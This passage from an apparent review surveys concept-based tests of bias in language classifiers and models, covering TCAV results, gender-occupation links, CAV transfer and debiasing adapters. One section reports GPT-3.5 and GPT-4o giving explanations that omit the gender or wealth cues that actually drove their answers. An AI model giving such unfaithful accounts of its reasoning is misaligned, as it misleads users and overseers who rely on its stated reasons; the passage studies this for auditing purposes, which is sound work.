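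Balkır and colleagues argue that procedural fairness also needs better measures. *Towards Procedural Fairness* (Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues, 2022) tried to provide one with a concept test. It measured how sensitive a classifier for several types of toxic language was to sentiment, which is reasonable evidence of toxicity, and compared this with the influence of words for identity groups. For some types of toxicity, the classifier had learned to use sentiment as expected, but the identity words outweighed it. This suggests training the classifier on texts where sentiment and other relevant concepts are better represented, a repair that a difference in error rates alone would not have pointed to.

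### Is gender a spurious concept?

Many researchers hope that making models more robust to new kinds of data will also make them fairer. If a model relies on an accidental pattern in its training data, such as a copyright tag on pictures of horses, removing that dependence should make it more accurate on new data and less biased. Balkır and colleagues cite evidence that this sometimes works for language models. But they argue that it isn't reliable for gender and occupation, because the link between them comes from systemic biases in who does which job rather than from an accident of the data. The link will therefore appear in many datasets that describe the real world accurately.

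The dietitians (92.8% women) and software engineers (16.2% women) in the biography dataset show why a model might use it. Suppose a classifier receives equal numbers of both, and some of the biographies fit either job equally well apart from the person's gender. If the biography is about a woman, the probability that she is a dietitian is

0.928 / (0.928 + 0.162) ≈ 0.85

If a biography is about a man, the probability that he is a software engineer rather than a dietitian is 0.838 / (0.838 + 0.072), or about 0.92. A classifier that guesses by gender gets about 88% of these biographies right, compared with 50% for one that ignores gender. But guessing by gender mislabels every male dietitian and every female software engineer. More biographies with the same proportions would only provide more evidence that gender improves accuracy. Balkır and colleagues therefore conclude that researchers have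 to make a normative decision not to reproduce the link between gender and occupation.

The link between zebras and the savannah also exists outside the training data, so having a real-world link can't be what separates gender from the savannah.

The two differ in why a concept is rejected. Whether a zebra classifier should rely on the background depends mainly on where it has to be accurate, and relying on it wrongs nobody. But a female software engineer can reasonably complain if a recruiter's system ranks her lower because she is a woman, even if the rule is accurate on average and the system's users are exactly like the people in the training data.

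Moral and statistical reasons can both favor removing gender information. The share of women in a job varies between countries and over time, so a classifier that depends on gender may become less accurate when used in another country or at a later time. Removing gender may also reduce accuracy very little, as in the TaCo experiment. A small loss makes the decision easier, but if the loss had been ten percentage points, people would still have had to decide whether a more accurate system was worth treating some applicants unfairly.

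Gender is therefore a spurious concept for predicting occupations, even though the link is real, because people have good reasons not to let it decide the answer. It might be good evidence for another task, such as diagnosing a disease that is much more common in women. No concept score can distinguish these two cases, so an auditor must decide which reasons for a prediction are acceptable before the score is of much use.

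### Relevant concepts that count for too much

A classifier can make errors by treating a concept as sufficient evidence for a label when it is only partial evidence. Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues examined this problem in abusive language classifiers in *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships* (2023). Abuse often contains words that express negative emotions, but so do people's accounts of being abused. A classifier that treats these words as sufficient evidence of abuse may remove posts by members of marginalised groups who are describing discrimination.

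The researchers compared three RoBERTa classifiers named after their training data: Civil Comments, Jigsaw and TweetEval. They used 140 hateful sentences that describe a group in very negative terms, and 140 that object to such descriptions, such as "You have to stop calling [IDENTITY] disgusting." To measure overuse, they averaged each classifier's accuracy across every possible threshold for labelling a sentence abusive, then subtracted the result from 1. A classifier that gave both types of sentence the same scores would get 0.50. TweetEval got 0.50, Civil Comments 0.41 and Jigsaw 0.40.

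They then checked whether TCAV could identify the worst classifier without these labelled sentences. They made the concept examples from a simple template, combining the name of a group with words for disgust or anger. Besides the usual TCAV score, they calculated a magnitude that takes account of the size of each sensitivity:

magnitude = (sum of all positive sensitivities) / (number of inputs)

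This addresses the weakness Schrouff and colleagues found with the coloured bars. Jigsaw and TweetEval both had an ordinary TCAV score of 1, but their magnitudes were 0.04 and 0.15. Of these, only TweetEval's was significantly higher than for random concepts in the same classifier. Civil Comments' magnitude of 0.05 was also significant.

In a further experiment, the researchers separated the emotions and used groups such as doctors and football players. The table shows their results for disgust and anger.

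| Classifier | Overuse of disgust | TCAV magnitude for disgust | Overuse of anger | TCAV magnitude for anger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Jigsaw | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| TweetEval | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.17 |

TweetEval is the worst on every measure, and the researchers conclude that the two approaches agree. But the approaches rank the other two classifiers in opposite orders, for sadness and fear as well as for the emotions in the table. The most worrying result is for anger, which Civil Comments overused almost as much as TweetEval did. Civil Comments had a magnitude of only 0.02, so someone who relied on the concept test would have considered it safe.

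One possible reason is that sensitivities have no common scale across networks. The test also used only 80 artificial sentences for each emotion. Nejadgholi and colleagues advise against using a sensitivity's magnitude as an absolute score or treating a low value as proof that a classifier has no fault. Their table suggests that even comparisons between classifiers need to be checked with real examples.

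### Finding abuse that a filter misses

A filter can also be unfair by failing to protect a group. Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2022), in *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors*, studied abuse of Asian people during the COVID-19 pandemic. It included explicit insults and swearing, as well as implicit abuse that required knowledge of the pandemic to recognise, such as "it is not covid 19 but wuhanvirus".

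A classifier trained on older Wikipedia comments had an F₁ score of 0.69 on a dataset of mostly explicit abuse and 0.27 on one of mostly implicit abuse. TCAV showed the same difference using only 100 example texts per concept, with scores of 0.96 for explicit anti-Asian abuse and 0.00 for implicit abuse from the second dataset. Random tweets also scored 0, so the 0.00 score shows only that the classifier had not learned to associate implicit abuse with the label.

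The usual way of making a CAV gave results that changed so much with the choice of random texts that the researchers couldn't reproduce them. They therefore averaged the activations of five concept examples at a time and repeated this 1,000 times with different examples.

They also used the concept scores to choose new training data. To judge whether a tweet was explicit, they averaged its activations with those of two explicitly abusive examples and computed the TCAV score of the result. An explicit tweet should leave the score near 1, while an implicit one should lower it. Adding the 3,000 tweets with the lowest scores to the training data raised the F₁ score on the mostly implicit dataset from 0.27 to 0.61, while the F₁ score on the Wikipedia comments stayed at 0.82. Adding 4,000 tweets chosen for the classifier's low confidence raised the score on the implicit dataset only to 0.54, and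 adding all 16,000 available tweets raised it to 0.58. This is good evidence that concept scores can be useful in practice, even if they are flawed as a measure of bias.

### Gender concepts that don't transfer

To test how a model uses gender, a concept method first has to recognise gender in the text. Fairness researchers have long built directions for this purpose. In *Evaluating Concept Discovery Methods for Sensitive Attributes in Language Models*, Schröder, Schulz and Hammer compared one of these methods with CAVs and concept bottlenecks. It takes a few words that stand for each group, averages their embeddings, and subtracts the average over all groups:

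direction for group i = (average embedding of group i) − (average over all groups)

The result is very similar to a CAV. The main difference is that the fairness method needs only a short list of words, while a CAV needs labelled texts.

CAVs trained and tested on the biographies recognised gender with an F₁ score of 0.91, but the score fell to 0.45 with CAVs from other datasets. For concept bottlenecks, it fell from 0.92 to 0.11. CAVs for race had an F₁ score of only 0.08 on tweets in African American English. They had learned from texts that mention race, while these tweets indicated it only through dialect.

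CAVs and bottlenecks worked best for the groups that appeared most often in their training data, while the method based on word lists worked better for marginalised groups than for majority groups. The researchers found none of the three methods convincing without further work. A "no bias" result could therefore mean only that the concept direction doesn't detect the group in the tested texts, so auditors should check this first.

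### An unbiased answer with a hidden reason

Large language models can explain their answers in words, but Matton and colleagues show that these explanations can leave out the concept that mattered. They gave GPT-3.5 descriptions of a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman applying for a nursing job. Across 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality, but never gender.

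To test this more generally, they used GPT-4o to list the concepts in a question and write versions in which one concept was changed or removed. They measured the effect of each concept C on a question x as

effect = average over the changed versions x′ of D(P(answer | x′) ‖ P(answer | x))

Here P is the distribution of the model's answers, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and larger the more they differ. The researchers then recorded how often the model's explanations cited each concept as a reason. They call explanations faithful if the concepts cited most often are also those with the largest effects, so their score is the correlation between how often concepts are cited and how large their effects are.

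On 30 questions adapted from BBQ, the average score was 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. The uncertainty ranges overlapped considerably, so the ranking is unreliable. Explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o consistently mentioned what the people in the questions were doing and omitted their social identity, regardless of which had affected the answer.

The bake sale question shows why a concept test can reveal more than a benchmark score. All three models nearly always answered "undetermined", as an unbiased model should. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o explained that the question was ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the information about wealth, both models frequently chose the man who had asked for help, although the question was still just as ambiguous. The mention of wealth must have made them more likely to answer "undetermined", probably because developers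 train models to avoid potentially harmful answers about social groups. For GPT-4o, wealth had an effect of 0.64, compared with 0.03 for the men's tasks, but its explanations always mentioned the tasks and never mentioned wealth.

So the models had given the right answer for a reason they didn't state, which may be harmless or even desirable when the reason is a safety measure. But when the researchers swapped the men's wealth instead, GPT-3.5 became more than twice as likely to choose the man asking for help, who was now the rich one. This bias against the rich man was contrary to the stereotype, and the explanations didn't mention it either.

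The study used few questions, and its models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores may not apply to current models. GPT-4o made some mistakes when rewriting the questions, and the method can't always separate closely related concepts. Instructing the models to avoid stereotypes didn't make their explanations more faithful and sometimes made them less so.

### What word scores can do for fairness

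Wang and colleagues carried out a much larger test of feature attribution, using hate-speech detection and three types of bias: race, gender and religion. They measured the unfairness of a single prediction by swapping the words for a group:

unfairness = |probability for the original text − average probability with other groups|

They then checked whether predictions with high unfairness also had high attribution scores for the group words. The best methods were generally good at finding these predictions. For Qwen3-4B and comments about race, the half of the predictions that one such method scored highest had an average unfairness of 5.02 percentage points, compared with 0.09 for the other half.

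Asking a language model to judge the predictions worked much less well. Qwen3-4B labeled only 86 of 4,000 predictions biased, and these were less unfair on average than the rest. GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, did better. The 399 predictions it labeled biased had an average unfairness of 4.42, compared with 2.35 for the others.

Attribution scores were not reliable for choosing the fairest of several models. Measuring unfairness directly on a few hundred validation texts worked better and usually took less computation. The researchers suggest that methods for reducing bias also change the attribution scores, which makes them hard to compare between models.

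The scores were more useful in training. The researchers added a penalty for relying on group words:

total loss = task loss + α × (average attribution score of the group words)

A larger α puts more weight on ignoring these words. Raising it consistently reduced the difference between groups in the share of hateful comments the model missed, often with little or no loss of accuracy. Several of the best explanation methods still detected biased predictions after this training, although it could in theory have hidden the bias from them. Attention scores became much less reliable.

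These results are more encouraging than the short list from 2022, but they depend on knowing which words to examine. Anyone with a list of group words could also swap them and measure the unfairness directly, so attribution scores have a limited advantage for finding biased predictions. The method also can't detect a bias against a dialect if no word on the list reveals the dialect. A concept direction could help, but only if it detects the dialect, which the CAVs for race failed to do.

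### Training against written stereotypes

Lan and colleagues use concepts to reduce bias in language models, but their concepts are written descriptions rather than directions in activations. They collected 3,953 stereotypes about gender from two datasets and had a language model write a fair version of each. For example, the fair version of the stereotype that women lack technical competence defines technical competence in terms of individual skills.

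They then trained an adapter, a small set of weights added to the model. In training, the model receives a neutral task with and without a stereotype in the prompt. The adapter learns to make the model's predictions with the stereotype match both those without it and those with the fair version. After training, the adapter switches on only if the input is similar enough to a stored stereotype.

The table shows the results for three models before and after this training. The ideal score is 0 for BBQ and 50 for the other two benchmarks.

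| Model | BBQ, ambiguous questions | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | −1.59 → −0.46 | 59.1 → 55.6 | 67.5 → 64.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.14 → 0.00 | 57.5 → 56.3 | 67.5 → 67.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.55 → 0.71 | 63.4 → 59.4 | 70.7 → 68.1 |

All nine scores improved, though some only slightly, and every model still preferred stereotypical sentences. However, Phi-4-mini's accuracy on ambiguous BBQ questions fell from 92.4% to 89.5%, and Llama's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 84.2% to 80.9%.

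The method uses concepts to try to reduce bias, but its success is still measured with outcome tests. A better BBQ score could mean the model relies less on a stereotype, or that it has become more cautious whenever a question mentions gender, as GPT-4o seemed to be when a question mentioned wealth. Removing gender from the questions, as Matton and colleagues did with wealth, would help distinguish these two possibilities.
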